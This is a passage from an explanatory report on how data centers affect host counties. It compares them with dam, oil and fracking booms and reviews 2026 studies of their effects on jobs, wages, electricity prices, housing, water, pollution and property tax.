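Severnini's 2014 version attributes the difference to the price of power. In 1947, manufacturers in counties with early dams paid about 45 percent less for electricity than those in counties without dams. High-voltage lines and better coal and gas plants then made cheap electricity available almost everywhere, and by 2000 the price difference was no longer significant. The early dam counties kept growing, probably because firms and workers had already clustered there. The result held without the TVA's dams, so cheap power seems to have attracted industry to other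 places, even though Kitchens found that TVA power contracts did little.

A dam built after 1950 is a better comparison for a data center than an early one. Both are expensive, need a large crew for a few years, and then send most of what they produce to customers elsewhere. Scarce grid capacity may be restoring some of the local advantage that early dams provided, since a county with a spare substation can accept an employer that other counties would have to turn away. However, a data center may use up all of that spare capacity itself.

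Shale counties and Maricopa are better guides to the effects on housing than crypto mines, which bring almost no workers. House prices in Maricopa rose about 4 percentage points more than in the comparison counties, and consumer prices about 5 points more. Wu and Liu do not attribute all of this to the chip plants, because the pandemic also affected prices. Construction workers at a data center would put similar pressure on housing, and the effect could be larger in a small county than it was in Phoenix.

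### After the boom

Oil towns show what can happen when a construction boom ends. Jacobsen and Parker (2016) tracked oil-rich counties in the American West from 1969 to 1998 and compared them with nearby rural counties without oil. Income per person had risen by more than 10 percent at the peak of the boom. After the bust ended, it was about 6 percent lower than it would likely have been without the boom. Unemployment payments rose as soon as the boom peaked and did not return to their old level.

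High wages during a boom can drive out other employers, and farm profits did fall. But Jacobsen and Parker think it mattered more that residents had invested in skills and equipment suited to the oil business, which were worth much less afterwards. Workers and business owners were slow to leave even as wages and profits fell. Over the whole period, the boom and bust together were still arguably good for the counties.

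The result looks worse for people of working age. *Are Resource Booms a Blessing or a Curse?* (Jacobsen, Parker and Winikoff, 2023), which followed households from 1969 to 2012, concludes that the effect on lifetime earnings was arguably negative for people under 55. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, households in counties that depended on oil gained $5,000 a year from 1975 to 1979 and $6,900 a year from 1980 to 1984, then lost more than $8,000 a year from 1985 to 1992. The gains total about $60,000 and the losses at least $64,000.

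The fracking boom has not ended as badly so far. Han and colleagues found no period when people from fracking counties earned significantly less than the comparison group. Drilling fell after 2014 but stayed above its pre-boom level. Oil and gas employment still dropped sharply while production kept growing, because output per worker in oil rose nearly fourfold. A data center could likewise greatly increase its computing power over its lifetime without adding staff.

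One data center building takes 12 to 18 months to build, which gives residents less time to specialize than a decade of drilling does. Electricians and pipefitters can also take their skills to other projects. The danger of specializing is greater in a county where a company keeps adding buildings for years. Local people may open hotels, buy rental houses or start contracting firms to serve several thousand builders, and then be left with only the 150 permanent workers and their families as customers.

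The end of construction doesn't have to hurt the public budget in the same way. In Texas, school revenue from shale rose and then fell quickly as drilling slowed. A data center becomes fully taxable only around the time the builders leave, so a county that has not waived the tax would receive the revenue just as most of the jobs end. Unless it had promised all of that money to the company, it could use some to help businesses that grew during construction find other customers.

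## Statistical studies of data centers, jobs and wages

In 2026, five research teams published studies that tracked employment in places that already host data centers, which is more direct evidence than studies of wind farms, chip plants or shale wells. Their estimates for a rural county range from no lasting gain to several hundred jobs. Communities usually see much higher numbers because companies and trade groups show them forecasts rather than estimates from existing sites.

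### How the forecasts are made

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, says in *One Mid-Sized Data Center Can Generate Nearly $700 Million in Economic Output* (2026) that a mid-sized data center supports more than 5,200 jobs a year during its two years of construction. Once a typical 50 MW facility is running, the Chamber expects it to support 740 jobs a year across the whole state. AGC, the American general contractors' association, cites a study that attributed nearly 9,700 jobs to building one mid-sized facility in Ohio. The two construction figures may be closer than they look, since 5,200 jobs in each of two years could also be counted as 10,400 one-year jobs.

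*Data Centers* (Santos Filho, 2026) describes a similar forecast from Brazil for a larger site. The consultancy FGV Projetos estimated that a 100 MW AI data center would create about 12,560 jobs during construction and 1,860 permanent ones. Scala Data Centers and Norgás commissioned the study. To reach 1,860 jobs, the 100 MW facility in the hypothetical county would have to create about 11 more jobs for each of the 150 on site, more than twice Moretti's high-tech multiplier of 4.9. The Chamber's rate gives 1,480 jobs, though many of those would be elsewhere in the state.

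The Brazilian number comes from an input-output model. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains that such models add up three kinds of jobs. Direct jobs are at the site, indirect jobs are at its suppliers, and induced jobs appear when site and supplier staff spend their wages.

Suppose the hypothetical data center spends $20 million a year on repairs and outside services, half of it at local firms. If those firms employ 8 people for every $1 million of sales, the model adds 80 indirect jobs. At $60,000 each, these workers earn $4.8 million, and the 150 people on site earn $15 million. If both groups spend 40 percent of their pay at local businesses that employ 10 people per $1 million of sales, the model adds 79 induced jobs. The total is 309 jobs, including the 150 on site, or about 2.1 for each direct job.

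The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If local firms get 80 percent of the $20 million instead of half, the total rises to 369. Using a national average for the local share will overstate the gain in a rural county, where fewer firms can do the work.

A more basic problem is that the model treats every job it counts as an additional one. Hicks points out in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* that this assumes an unlimited supply of available workers. If a data center hires a hospital's electrician and the hospital can't find a replacement, the model counts one new job, but the county still has the same number of people working. In economists' terms, the gross gain is one job and the net gain is zero.

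Input-output models can produce small estimates. Hicks praises a 2019 study of data centers in Sarpy County, Nebraska, that forecast 154 jobs a year during a single facility's construction and 37 during its operation. The Chamber used a more elaborate model, REMI PI+, in which wages, prices and migration can respond to new spending. But its results are still forecasts that depend on the analysts' assumptions about the project, while the statistical studies start from records of actual employment.

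### What the five studies found

*Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (Yue and Zeng, 2026) compares counties before and after their first data center opened with similar counties that had none. In the first three years, employment was about 0.9 percent, wages 1.1 percent and the number of business establishments 1 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. In the longer term, the gains grew to about 3.5 percent for employment, 5 percent for wages and 4.7 percent for establishments.

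The gains behind these averages were concentrated in metropolitan counties, where employment rose by 4.1 percent and wages by 5.5 percent. The effects in less populous counties were negligible, although unemployment fell slightly in non-metropolitan counties. *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?*, a summary from Yue's university, Georgia Tech, explains that cities already have the contractors, engineers and suppliers that data centers need. Rural facilities often have fewer than 100 permanent workers and bring in many specialized services from outside the county.

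Bahar and Wright's results changed substantially during 2026. In the May draft, they defined large facilities as those over 100,000 square feet and left established hubs such as Northern Virginia out of their 93 host counties. Six years after the first opening, private employment was 4.2 percent higher than in the weighted combinations of comparison counties. Employment was 11 percent higher in construction and 22 percent higher in the information sector, which includes telecommunications, publishing and data processing. Two other methods gave total gains of 5.2 and 5.4 percent. The main estimate was equivalent to roughly 4,400 more jobs in the median host county.

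The revision, which Brookings summarizes, covers about 1,500 facilities and uses the 52 cancelled projects as the comparison. Over the first decade, employment rose by 56 percent in data processing and 43 percent in telecommunications. For a typical county, those increases imply only about 100 to 200 jobs, a count that seems to leave out shops, restaurants and builders. Wages did not change. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all donate to Brookings, but the revision made the results less favorable to them.

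Alvarez and colleagues also revised their study. The new version, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, replaces the earlier instruments with two others. They identify places where the terrain made long-distance fiber routes cheap to build, often along railroads, and places with an access point to the fiber network, and combine these with the growth of large facilities outside the United States. The new instrument does not systematically predict how counties were doing before the data center boom, which makes it more credible. Alvarez and colleagues find lasting gains in employment and in the number of establishments, and gains in construction that are stronger in the short run.

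In the May draft, Alvarez and colleagues estimated that when a county's cumulative data center revenue grew about 2.7-fold, its total employment rose by 3.9 percent between 1995 and 2020. When they compared counties only with others in the same state, the estimate fell to 2.6 percent and was no longer statistically significant. The construction effect fell from 7.1 percent to 0.3 percent. Part of the original result may therefore have come from states that were growing quickly for other reasons. Estimates using the new instrument might change less in the same within-state comparison.

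The most pessimistic results come from Texas. Hicks, Boyce and colleagues (2026) studied the state's 254 counties from 2000 to 2024 in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets: Evidence from the Texas Experience*. They found a short-term rise in construction employment but no significant lasting job growth in the information sector or in professional and technical services. Hicks had earlier estimated about 195 more jobs in non-residential building for each data center that opened.

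Researchers at the MIT Center for Real Estate studied 1,584 data centers that operated between 2000 and 2023, according to *This New Study Shows If Data Centers Are Actually Creating New Jobs* (Corbett, 2026). They measured jobs per megawatt, which makes their estimate easier to apply to a particular project. The gain in local employment was slight in the first couple of years and reached about 2.74 jobs per megawatt after three to five years. Most of the jobs were in transportation and warehousing or in professional and technical services, with little change in shops and restaurants.

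Data centers may not have caused the growth in warehousing jobs, since they have no obvious need for them. Warehouses also benefit from cheap, flat land with good access, so they may be growing in the same places.

The table applies each result to the hypothetical county and its 10,000 private-sector jobs.

| Source | Evidence | Main result for jobs | Jobs in the hypothetical county |
|---|---|---|---|
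| Santos Filho, on the FGV forecast | Input-output model | 1,860 permanent jobs per 100 MW | 1,860, if all were local |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | REMI PI+ model | 740 jobs statewide per 50 MW | Up to 1,480 |
| Bahar and Wright, May draft | 93 host counties and weighted comparison counties, 2003–2024 | 4.2% overall, 5.6% in smaller host counties | 420 to 560 |
| Yue and Zeng | Host counties and similar counties without data centers | 4.1% in metropolitan counties, negligible elsewhere | 410 if metropolitan, otherwise about 0 |
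| MIT, as reported by Corbett | 1,584 data centers, 2000–2023 | 2.74 jobs per MW | 274 |
| Bahar and Wright's revision, in Brookings | About 1,500 facilities and 52 cancelled projects, 2003–2024 | 100 to 200 jobs in a typical host county | 100 to 200 |
| Hicks and colleagues | 254 Texas counties, 2000–2024 | Short-term construction gain only | About 0 in the long run |
| Alvarez and colleagues | Fiber routes and access points as an instrument | Lasting gain | Depends on the site's revenue |

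When a study finds no long-run effect on employment, either other employers lost about as many workers as the data center hired, or the change was too small to detect.

### Earlier growth and the comparison group

The larger estimates are hard to believe when converted from percentages into jobs. In Bahar and Wright's May draft, the median host county gained about 4,400 jobs, and the median number of large data centers per county was two. At 125 staff each, the midpoint Bahar and Wright use, two data centers would employ 250 people, so each direct job would have to create about 17 others. At the MIT rate of jobs per megawatt, 4,400 jobs would require about 1,600 MW of data centers.

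The draft also gives a much lower multiplier of 2.27 for the median county with only hyperscale facilities, which had 36,400 jobs and four data centers. Bahar and Wright calculated it using a gain of 4.5 percent, which comes from all types of host county. The average gain in hyperscale-only counties was 3.3 percent, which would give a multiplier of about 1.4, but that average includes the first years after opening, when the gains were smaller.

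Yue and Zeng's metropolitan result has the same problem. The median county that hosts only colocation facilities had 366,000 private-sector jobs, and 4.1 percent of that is about 15,000. Some of these counties attract many more data centers after the first one, but 15,000 jobs would still be a lot for facilities that employ so few people to create.

A simpler explanation is that companies chose counties that were about to grow anyway. Alvarez and colleagues make this criticism of Yue and Zeng's method, but the May draft of their own study may have had a similar weakness. In that draft's instruments, a county's 1980 share of the college-educated urban population predicted data center growth much more strongly than its distance to fiber did. In one version, which Alvarez and colleagues present only as a diagnostic, having a data center raised employment by about 19 percent over 25 years. For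 the hypothetical county, that would be about 1,900 jobs, slightly more than the Brazilian forecast.

If data centers caused the growth, we would also expect counties with more of them to gain more. In Bahar and Wright's May draft, total employment rose by 4 to 5 percent whether a county had one large facility, two or three, or at least four. The draft's synthetic control estimates were 5.8 percent for counties with one facility and 2.5 percent for those with several. Yue and Zeng found larger gains where several data centers opened within five years of the first, but this pattern could also appear if companies keep building in counties that are doing well.

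Choosing better comparison counties is hard. Bahar and Wright used only the 868 comparison counties with a high-voltage substation, which could in principle have hosted a data center, but the estimate barely changed, from 4.1 to 3.9 percent. The 52 cancelled projects are a small comparison group but probably a better one, and the revised estimate also best matches the effect that a site with 50 to 200 workers could plausibly have.

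The Texas results are closer to the revision than they seem. Hicks's earlier estimate for data processing was 153 jobs per data center, near the middle of Bahar and Wright's range of 100 to 200. The estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so he concluded there was no net effect. A gain of that size would be easy to miss in a state whose large counties add or lose thousands of jobs every year.

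### Rural and metropolitan counties

The studies seem to contradict each other about rural and nonmetropolitan areas, which matter most here. Yue and Zeng found negligible gains outside metropolitan areas, while Bahar and Wright's May draft found larger gains in rural counties (5.6 percent) than in urban ones (3.3 percent).

Much of the conflict comes from different definitions of "rural." Bahar and Wright split the host counties in half by employment and called the smaller half rural. Since the median host county gained about 4,400 jobs from a 4.2 percent increase, it must have had around 105,000 private-sector jobs. A county with 90,000 jobs would have counted as rural, although it could easily contain a medium-sized city. Yue and Zeng's metropolitan group probably includes many such places.

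The difference between Bahar and Wright's two groups may also be chance, because the margins of error overlap, running from about 1.4 to 10 percent for the smaller counties and 1.2 to 5.3 percent for the larger ones. Both estimates also come from the draft whose results shrank after revision, so the rural one is weak evidence that struggling counties gain more.

Yue and Zeng's rural result is more convincing than their metropolitan one. A bias toward fast-growing counties would overstate the benefits of data centers, yet they still found almost no benefit in less populous places. The rural result also fits the evidence from the edge of Italy's aided region, where factory jobs never led to growth in services.

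Unemployment can fall slightly even when studies find no clear rise in employment. Suppose the hypothetical county has 600 unemployed people and the data center hires 30 of them. The number of unemployed people falls by 5 percent, which researchers might detect, but employment rises by only 0.3 percent, which they probably would not. The jobs would help those 30 people, but they would be far too few to revive the region.

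### Which data centers attract other firms

A remote county is more likely to get a hyperscale facility than a colocation one, so it matters which type attracts other businesses. In Bahar and Wright's May draft, information-sector employment rose by 43 percent in counties with only hyperscale facilities and did not rise in counties with only colocation. When they compared counties of similar size, it rose by 29 percent with hyperscale and fell slightly with colocation. They think hyperscale companies bring in fiber contractors and network management firms, while colocation tenants keep most of their staff elsewhere.

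The number of information businesses also rose by 26 percent in the hyperscale counties, so some of the growth seems to have come from new firms. Only 12 of those counties had data six years after the opening. The percentages are large partly because the counties started with so little. In the median hyperscale county, a 43 percent increase was about 290 jobs.

In a companion paper, *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?*, Bahar and Wright (2026) used online job advertisements to study which kinds of businesses were hiring at different distances from 99 hyperscale sites. After a site opened, job postings by other data center and cloud companies rose by 184 percent within 5 km. Postings by streaming and media companies rose by 133 percent 5 to 10 km away, and postings by web-search and information companies rose by 59 percent 10 to 25 km away.

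Bahar and Wright interpret this as internet companies moving close to the computing they use. But job postings by media companies fell by 27 percent within 5 km, and postings by software publishers did not rise at any distance. With six industries tested at three distances each, a few large results will probably appear by chance. The strongest result, based on 17 sites, is that data centers attract more data centers. These would bring a struggling county more tax revenue and construction, but each would employ few people and use a lot of power.

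The revised study supports a smaller hyperscale advantage. Data processing grew around both hyperscale and colocation sites, but telecommunications grew only around hyperscale sites. The telecommunications difference is not entirely settled, because the companion paper had found that the sector grew by 46 percent in hyperscale counties and 36 percent in colocation counties.

In Texas, neither large nor small data centers attracted clusters of high-tech employers. Hicks and colleagues suggest that this is because AI training can run far from the people who use the results. A software company gains little from being next door to a training campus, and most of its staff would rather live in a city. Remote counties therefore have reason to expect less from training sites than older evidence on cloud data centers suggests.

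### Displacement and pay

A host county's new jobs may come at the expense of its neighbors. In the May draft, Bahar and Wright checked this by looking at 155 counties next to hyperscale hosts and found no sign of job losses. Employment there rose by 1.1 to 1.4 percent in the first three years, then returned to about where it would have been otherwise. They also repeated the analysis for commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most people both live and work, and found that total employment rose by 1.7 percent.

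The 1.7 percent gain is less reassuring than it looks because the host zones were probably growing for other reasons. The average host zone had about 780,000 private-sector jobs, so the gain would be around 13,000 jobs, several times the gain in the median host county. Construction employment barely rose across the zones, although it rose by 11 percent in the host counties. Builders may have moved from one part of the zone to another, or the zones may be so large that the extra building work hardly changes the total.

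Some displacement happens within a single industry and county. Hicks found lasting job growth in the narrow category that includes data center operators, but none in the information sector as a whole, which suggests that other information employers shrank. Nationally, the data processing industry has gained 256,000 jobs since 2010, while wired telecommunications has lost 294,000. Hicks thinks some of these workers are the same people doing similar work for companies now classified in a different industry. The 56 percent rise in data processing employment that Bahar and Wright found could include a few such workers, although telecommunications employment also rose in the areas with data centers that they studied.

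Data centers can also raise a county's average wage without anyone getting a raise. If 10,000 people in the hypothetical county earn an average of $45,000 and 150 data center workers arrive earning $100,000 each, the average rises by 1.8 percent. Bahar and Wright's May draft tested for this with separate records for people who stayed in their jobs. Those workers' earnings rose by 3.3 percent, which suggested that local employers were paying more. But the revision found no change in wages, so the earlier gain probably came from growth unrelated to data centers.

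Tax records in Alvarez and colleagues' May draft also suggest that data centers bring more earners rather than higher pay per earner. Total wages and the number of tax returns both rose by 5.9 percent, so wages per return did not change. When the draft compares only places within the same state, wages per return rise by about 1.4 percent. Yue and Zeng's 5 percent is therefore the only large estimate of a wage gain that still stands, and it comes almost entirely from metropolitan counties. Residents of a struggling county cannot count on higher pay, especially if the data center also raises their living costs.

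### From older data centers to AI campuses

These results come mostly from data centers that are small by today's standards. Bahar and Wright's data end in 2024, so their six-year estimates can only come from counties whose first large facility opened by 2018. The MIT data end in 2023, so five-year effects must also come from facilities that opened by 2018. Data centers that opened between 2010 and 2023 averaged 21 MW, which corresponds to 58 jobs at the MIT rate. Microsoft's planned site in Pecos, Texas, is 2,000 MW, and Meta's Hyperion campus should eventually reach 5,000 MW, according to MSCI (2026), a financial data company.

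The old jobs-per-megawatt estimates are far too high for the new, larger sites. At 2.74 jobs per megawatt, the Pecos site would support about 5,500 jobs, but Microsoft told Skinner to expect hundreds of long-term roles. Even 900 would be only 0.45 per megawatt. Food & Water Watch's estimate of 23,000 permanent jobs nationwide works out to about 1.5 per megawatt in 2024, the same rate as in the hypothetical county. A campus with 20 times the capacity doesn't need 20 times as many guards and technicians, so the number of jobs per megawatt should keep falling.

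Larger campuses could still have larger total effects. In the May draft, the gain was 6.4 percent for counties that entered between 2015 and 2019 and 2.9 percent for those that entered between 2008 and 2014. Bahar and Wright think the later gain was larger because data centers were getting bigger. Some recently announced projects are also large. Amazon plans to spend $25 billion on data centers at several sites in Mississippi and create 2,000 skilled jobs, which is $12.5 million per job. The plan would matter to the counties involved if the jobs appear and local people get them.

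The older studies are more likely to underestimate the effects of today's projects on construction employment than on other outcomes. A campus the size of the one in Pecos needs thousands of builders and can take years to complete, which makes the effects both larger and harder to interpret. Bahar and Wright found that construction employment in host counties was still 11 percent higher after six years. However, about half of those counties had gained more than one large facility, so the apparently lasting gain may just reflect later construction projects. The Texas study found only a short-term rise, and the revised version of Alvarez and colleagues' study also found stronger construction effects over shorter periods.

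Few of the counties in these studies are likely to have lost several thousand construction jobs at once when a single campus was finished. A remote county with a campus that large could see much larger gains during construction than the older estimates, and much larger losses when it ends. The oil towns of the 1980s are probably a better guide to that boom and bust than any data center built before 2020.

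## Effects on electricity bills, housing and water

Few residents of a host county will work at the data center, but nearly all of them pay for electricity, housing and water. If those prices rise and wages don't, most residents can be worse off even if employment grows.

### How one large customer changes everyone's bill

A utility has fixed costs, such as lines and plants it has already built, and energy costs, which grow with use. Suppose a utility sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year, enough for about 100,000 homes. If its fixed costs are $60 million a year and it buys power at 5 cents per kWh, it has to charge an average of 11 cents per kWh.

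The hypothetical 100 MW data center then connects and uses another 500 million kWh a year. More expensive power plants have to run, which raises the price of power to 5.5 cents. If the existing lines and plants have room, the same $60 million is spread over 1,500 million kWh, and the average price falls to 9.5 cents. If the utility must spend another $45 million a year on new lines and plants, the average rises to 12.5 cents. The average stays the same as before the data center connected if that extra spending is $22.5 million a year.

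Regulators can change who bears the cost. If they make the data center pay the whole $45 million itself, everyone else pays 9.5 cents.

### Conflicting estimates of retail prices

Yue and Zeng, in *Why better‑off cities and towns see more benefits from data centers*, estimate that retail electricity prices rose by about 5 percent after a data center began operating. A household that spends $1,800 a year on electricity would pay $90 more. They could measure the effect only in counties where the utility's territory was small enough to isolate it, and they found it harder to estimate than their other results.

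Alvarez and colleagues measured the average electricity price paid by all customers in a county, including businesses. In their May draft, 2.7-fold growth in a county's data center revenue raised that price by 0.9 percent between 1995 and 2020. The true figure may be much larger, because the draft appears to report cents as percentages. It has the average county's price rising by only 3.8 percent over those 25 years, while the national average rose by nearly 4 cents per kWh, from about 7 cents to 10.6 cents. If so, the effect is 0.9 cents per kWh, or more than 8 percent of the 2020 price.

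Either way, the effect nearly vanishes when the comparison is limited to counties in the same state. Data centers may have had no effect, or large utilities may have spread the cost across most of a state, so that counties without data centers paid too. In the revised version, Alvarez and colleagues still find higher electricity prices, but the increases appear later.

Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) reach the opposite conclusion for households in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* Watten and Blanford work at EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electric utilities. The paper compares states from 2015 to 2024, using the length of each state's highways in the 1947 interstate plan as an instrument because long-distance fiber usually follows highways. They report that doubling data center capacity lowers residential prices by 3.5 percent, though that figure corresponds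 to 2.7-fold growth and a doubling gives about 2.4 percent. They report an effect about half as large for 2019–2024.

This result depends heavily on the instrument. A simpler comparison of changes within states found a fall of only 0.3 percent. For a given population and economy, a state with more miles of highway is probably larger and more thinly populated, and it may have cheap power for other reasons. Watten and colleagues compare states within the same region, which removes only part of this problem.

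The three findings may still be compatible. A state's average price can fall while a small utility near a campus has to raise its own. Timing also matters, because national electricity demand barely grew for most of the 2010s, which left spare capacity. Wholesale and retail prices can also move in opposite directions. *Processing Power*, a Dallas Fed working paper, estimates that existing data centers have raised wholesale power prices by 3 to 5 percent nationwide. If wholesale power makes up half of a household's bill, a 4 percent rise in wholesale prices adds 2 percent to the bill, which savings on fixed costs could outweigh.

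Past savings may not continue. Watten and colleagues warn that backlogs for gas turbines and shortages of transformers could make new supply more expensive than old, which would reverse their result. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) estimates that household costs in Texas would rise by 1.64 cents per kWh if developers completed all 371 announced projects, or 38.9 GW, by 2030. That is about $200 a year for a home that uses 12,000 kWh. Higher wholesale prices would cause 68 percent of the increase and new transmission lines the rest. Building gas plants near the data centers would cut the increase to 0.92 cents, while leaving data centers out of the group that shares transmission costs would raise it to 1.87 cents.

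### Capacity costs in PJM

PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. It pays power plants to be available when demand peaks, at a price set by auction, and utilities pass the cost on to customers. These payments rose from $2.2 billion one year to $14.7 billion the next, and Brookings attributes nearly two thirds of the increase to data centers. The higher charges reached bills in mid-2025, after the period Watten and colleagues studied.

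PJM's July 2026 capacity auction, for the year starting in June 2028, cleared at the price cap of $325 per megawatt per day and totaled $16.4 billion. According to BTW Media, PJM's independent market monitor attributes $6.3 billion of that total (38 percent) to data centers, along with $29.4 billion (46 percent) of the total for the last four auctions. PJM (2026) notes that customers' costs differ from the auction total because some utilities own plants or have contracts that shield them from the auction price.

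Capacity is also only part of the wholesale bill. The monitor estimates that data center load made up 9 percent of all PJM wholesale costs so far in 2026 (reported in Howland, 2026), which gives a better sense of the overall burden. Total wholesale costs had risen 46 percent to $56.7 billion.

PJM's rules may have made the increase worse. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, argue that errors in the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They write for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on AI infrastructure. Even if they are right, data centers could still have contributed to the increase, because a badly designed auction can raise prices more for the same growth in demand.

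Customers may also be paying for data centers that never open. In November 2026, state ratepayer advocates and the monitor asked PJM to delay its December auction until it removes data centers from the demand forecast (Howland 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*). The monitor wants new data centers to bring their own generation or buy it separately through 15-year contracts.

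### House prices and rents

House prices seem to rise somewhat in counties that host data centers. In their revised study, Bahar and Wright compare built projects with cancelled ones and estimate an increase of 2 to 5 percent. In their May draft, Alvarez and colleagues estimate an increase of 17.7 percent when data center revenue grows 2.7-fold, or 13.6 percent when they compare counties within the same state.

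The gap is smaller than it looks because Alvarez and colleagues express the gain as a share of the 1995 price, and average prices had more than doubled by 2020. As a share of what houses would have cost in 2020, the gain is about 8.5 percent, or 6.5 percent within states. Their estimates also cover 25 years of growth, while Bahar and Wright measure the effect of a county's first large facility. The comparison with cancelled projects is probably the better guide to the effect of a single new campus.

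A county average can hide falls in house prices close to a data center. The Close's *New Research Offers Mixed Findings on Data Centers and Home Values* (2026) describes a national study in which hyperscale openings lowered nearby house prices by 6.8 percent, with the effect fading beyond about 14 km. Noise is one plausible reason. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* reports measured levels of 40 to 59 decibels in communities near data centers. The usual American guideline for avoiding outdoor annoyance is a day-and-night average of 55 decibels.

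Other studies find no such loss. Schar School's *Home Prices Are Higher When the House Is Near a Data Center* (2025) found that homes in Northern Virginia sold for more the closer they were to a data center, although data centers there are in the same areas as highways and offices that buyers also want to be near. A Realtor.com analysis in Atlanta Agent Magazine's *Is the data center boom affecting residential real estate?* found that sale prices rose 1 percent in the first year, but the gain had disappeared by the second. The hyperscale study is a better guide for a rural county than the evidence from Northern Virginia.

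Rents probably rise most during construction, but there is little direct evidence. Liu (2026), in *The Effect of Data Center Development on Local Housing Prices and Rents*, compared homes within 1.5 miles of data centers in Virginia and Texas with homes 5 to 10 miles away and found an average effect on house prices close to zero. The thesis measures the effect of completion, which is about when the builders leave, so it is a poor test of how construction affects rents.

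Construction workers could cause a rental shortage in the hypothetical county. Suppose 4,000 of its 12,000 households rent and another 300 rental homes are empty. Construction employs 1,800 to 4,500 people. If half commute from outside the county and the rest live three to a home, they would need 300 to 750 homes, enough to fill every vacancy even at the low end.

New housing could relieve this. Yue and Zeng found that building permits rose by 16.1 percent in host counties, although the benefit may come after the data centers' construction workers have left. Data centers can also make land too expensive for housing. In one Northern Virginia county, according to *Big Tech Is Buying Up America's Land*, the price of some rural land has risen from tens of thousands of dollars an acre to more than $3 million. At that price, with four houses to the acre, the land alone would cost more than $750,000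 per house.

### Water and air pollution

Many data centers cool their servers by evaporating water. If the hypothetical facility evaporated one liter per kWh, it would use 500 million liters a year, about as much as 1,200 American households use, which is a tenth of the number in the county. A closed-loop system, which recirculates its water, would use far less but would usually need more electricity.

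In their revised study, Alvarez and colleagues find a sustained rise in withdrawals by public water systems in counties where data centers grew. Some of the rise may come from households and other businesses as the county grows, and the measure leaves out data centers with their own wells. Withdrawals are also a poor measure of scarcity, because a volume that is trivial beside a large river may be serious in a dry county. As with electricity, a water system with spare capacity can spread its costs over more sales, while one that needs a new treatment plant may have to raise everyone's rates.

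Pollution from data centers comes mostly from the power plants that supply them. Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, estimates that generating electricity for American data centers caused about $25 billion of damage in 2025 (range $10 billion to $33 billion). Greenhouse gases account for 80 percent of the damage, and the rest is mainly early deaths from fine particles. The total is about 10 cents per kWh, of which 2 cents comes from air pollution that harms people's health.

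At that rate the hypothetical data center would cause about $10 million a year in health damage, not far below its $14 million in property tax. Most of the harm would occur near and downwind of the power plants, which may be far from the host county. Muller uses the average pollution from each region's power plants, but gas and coal plants often supply additional demand, so the true damage from a new data center could be higher.

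On-site generators pollute the area around a data center. A study commissioned by the Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia nonprofit, estimated the health damage from one data center that generates its own power at $53 million to $99 million a year, according to Fortune (2026).

### Who gains and who loses

Homeowners are likely to see their homes gain value. A 3.5 percent rise, the middle of Bahar and Wright's range, adds $7,000 to a $200,000 house, but the owner benefits only by selling or borrowing against it, and may owe more property tax in the meantime. A family close to the campus could lose $13,600 on a house of the same price if the 6.8 percent estimate applies to them.

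Renters are in the weakest position. If rents also rise by 3.5 percent, a tenant paying $900 a month would owe $378 more a year. Yue and Zeng's 5 percent increase on a $1,800 annual electricity bill would bring the total to about $470. Bahar and Wright's revision found no rise in wages to offset this. Across 4,000 renting households, the rent increase would transfer about $1.5 million a year from tenants to landlords.

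Builders who work on data centers do very well. Spending on data center construction rose over 32 percent in 2025, while overall construction spending fell by more than 1 percent, according to *Construction of data centers booms, as does opposition* (Juriga and Ray, 2026). Homebuilders compete with these projects for land and electricians.

Existing employers that use a lot of power can face much higher bills. Utility Dive reports an estimate that the monthly capacity charge for a 10 MW industrial customer in PJM will rise from around $6,000 in 2024 to roughly $70,000 in 2028. The increase is about $768,000 a year, enough to pay 11 workers $70,000 each. Data centers account for only part of it, but a factory that cuts jobs in response could offset a noticeable share of a data center's 150 jobs.

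**Utility customers outside the taxing county** help pay for infrastructure but receive none of the property tax. Households throughout Dominion's Virginia territory will pay for 55 percent of the nearly $8 billion in infrastructure the utility plans, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Virginia’s Data Center Alley Is a Cautionary Tale for Equity and Climate*.

The capacity charges that PJM's monitor attributes to data centers come to about $110 per person per year, if customers pay them in full and the cost spreads evenly. Residents of a county of 30,000 people would pay about $3.3 million a year, whether or not the county has a data center. If the county turns a project down and the company builds elsewhere in PJM, residents still pay roughly the same and the county gives up the $14 million in property tax. Each county therefore has a reason to host, even if the region would be better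 off with fewer data centers.

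## Tax revenue and the cost of exemptions

Property tax revenue is usually a county's best reason to host a data center. But counties often waive much of that tax to win a project, and most states also waive the sales tax on the servers. A bigger tax base can also reduce state aid to local schools.

### Which taxes a data center pays

| What governments tax | Who usually collects it | How the revenue changes over time |
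|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | County, city and school district | Fairly steady |
| Servers and other equipment | The same local governments, where the state allows it | Falls as equipment ages, rises when the owner replaces it |
| Purchases of equipment | Mostly the state, with a local share | High at opening and at each replacement |
| Electricity | State or local government | Follows the amount of power the site uses |
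| Workers' pay and spending | Mostly the state | Small, because there are few workers |

Local governments get most of the tax revenue from data centers. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) estimates that investments data center companies made in fiscal 2024 and 2025 would bring localities about $3.6 billion and the state $1.7 billion over five years.

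The tax on equipment can bring in as much as the tax on land and buildings. Prince William County, Virginia, collected $293.7 million from data centers in 2024, according to its *2024 Data Center Revenue Report* (2025). Land and buildings accounted for $144.2 million, and most of the rest came from equipment. Neighboring Loudoun County taxes equipment at $4.15 per $100 of assessed value, about five times its rate of $0.805 on land and buildings. Buddy Rizer, who runs Loudoun's economic development department, told WUSA9, a Washington television station, that the equipment tax was the county's biggest source of data center revenue.

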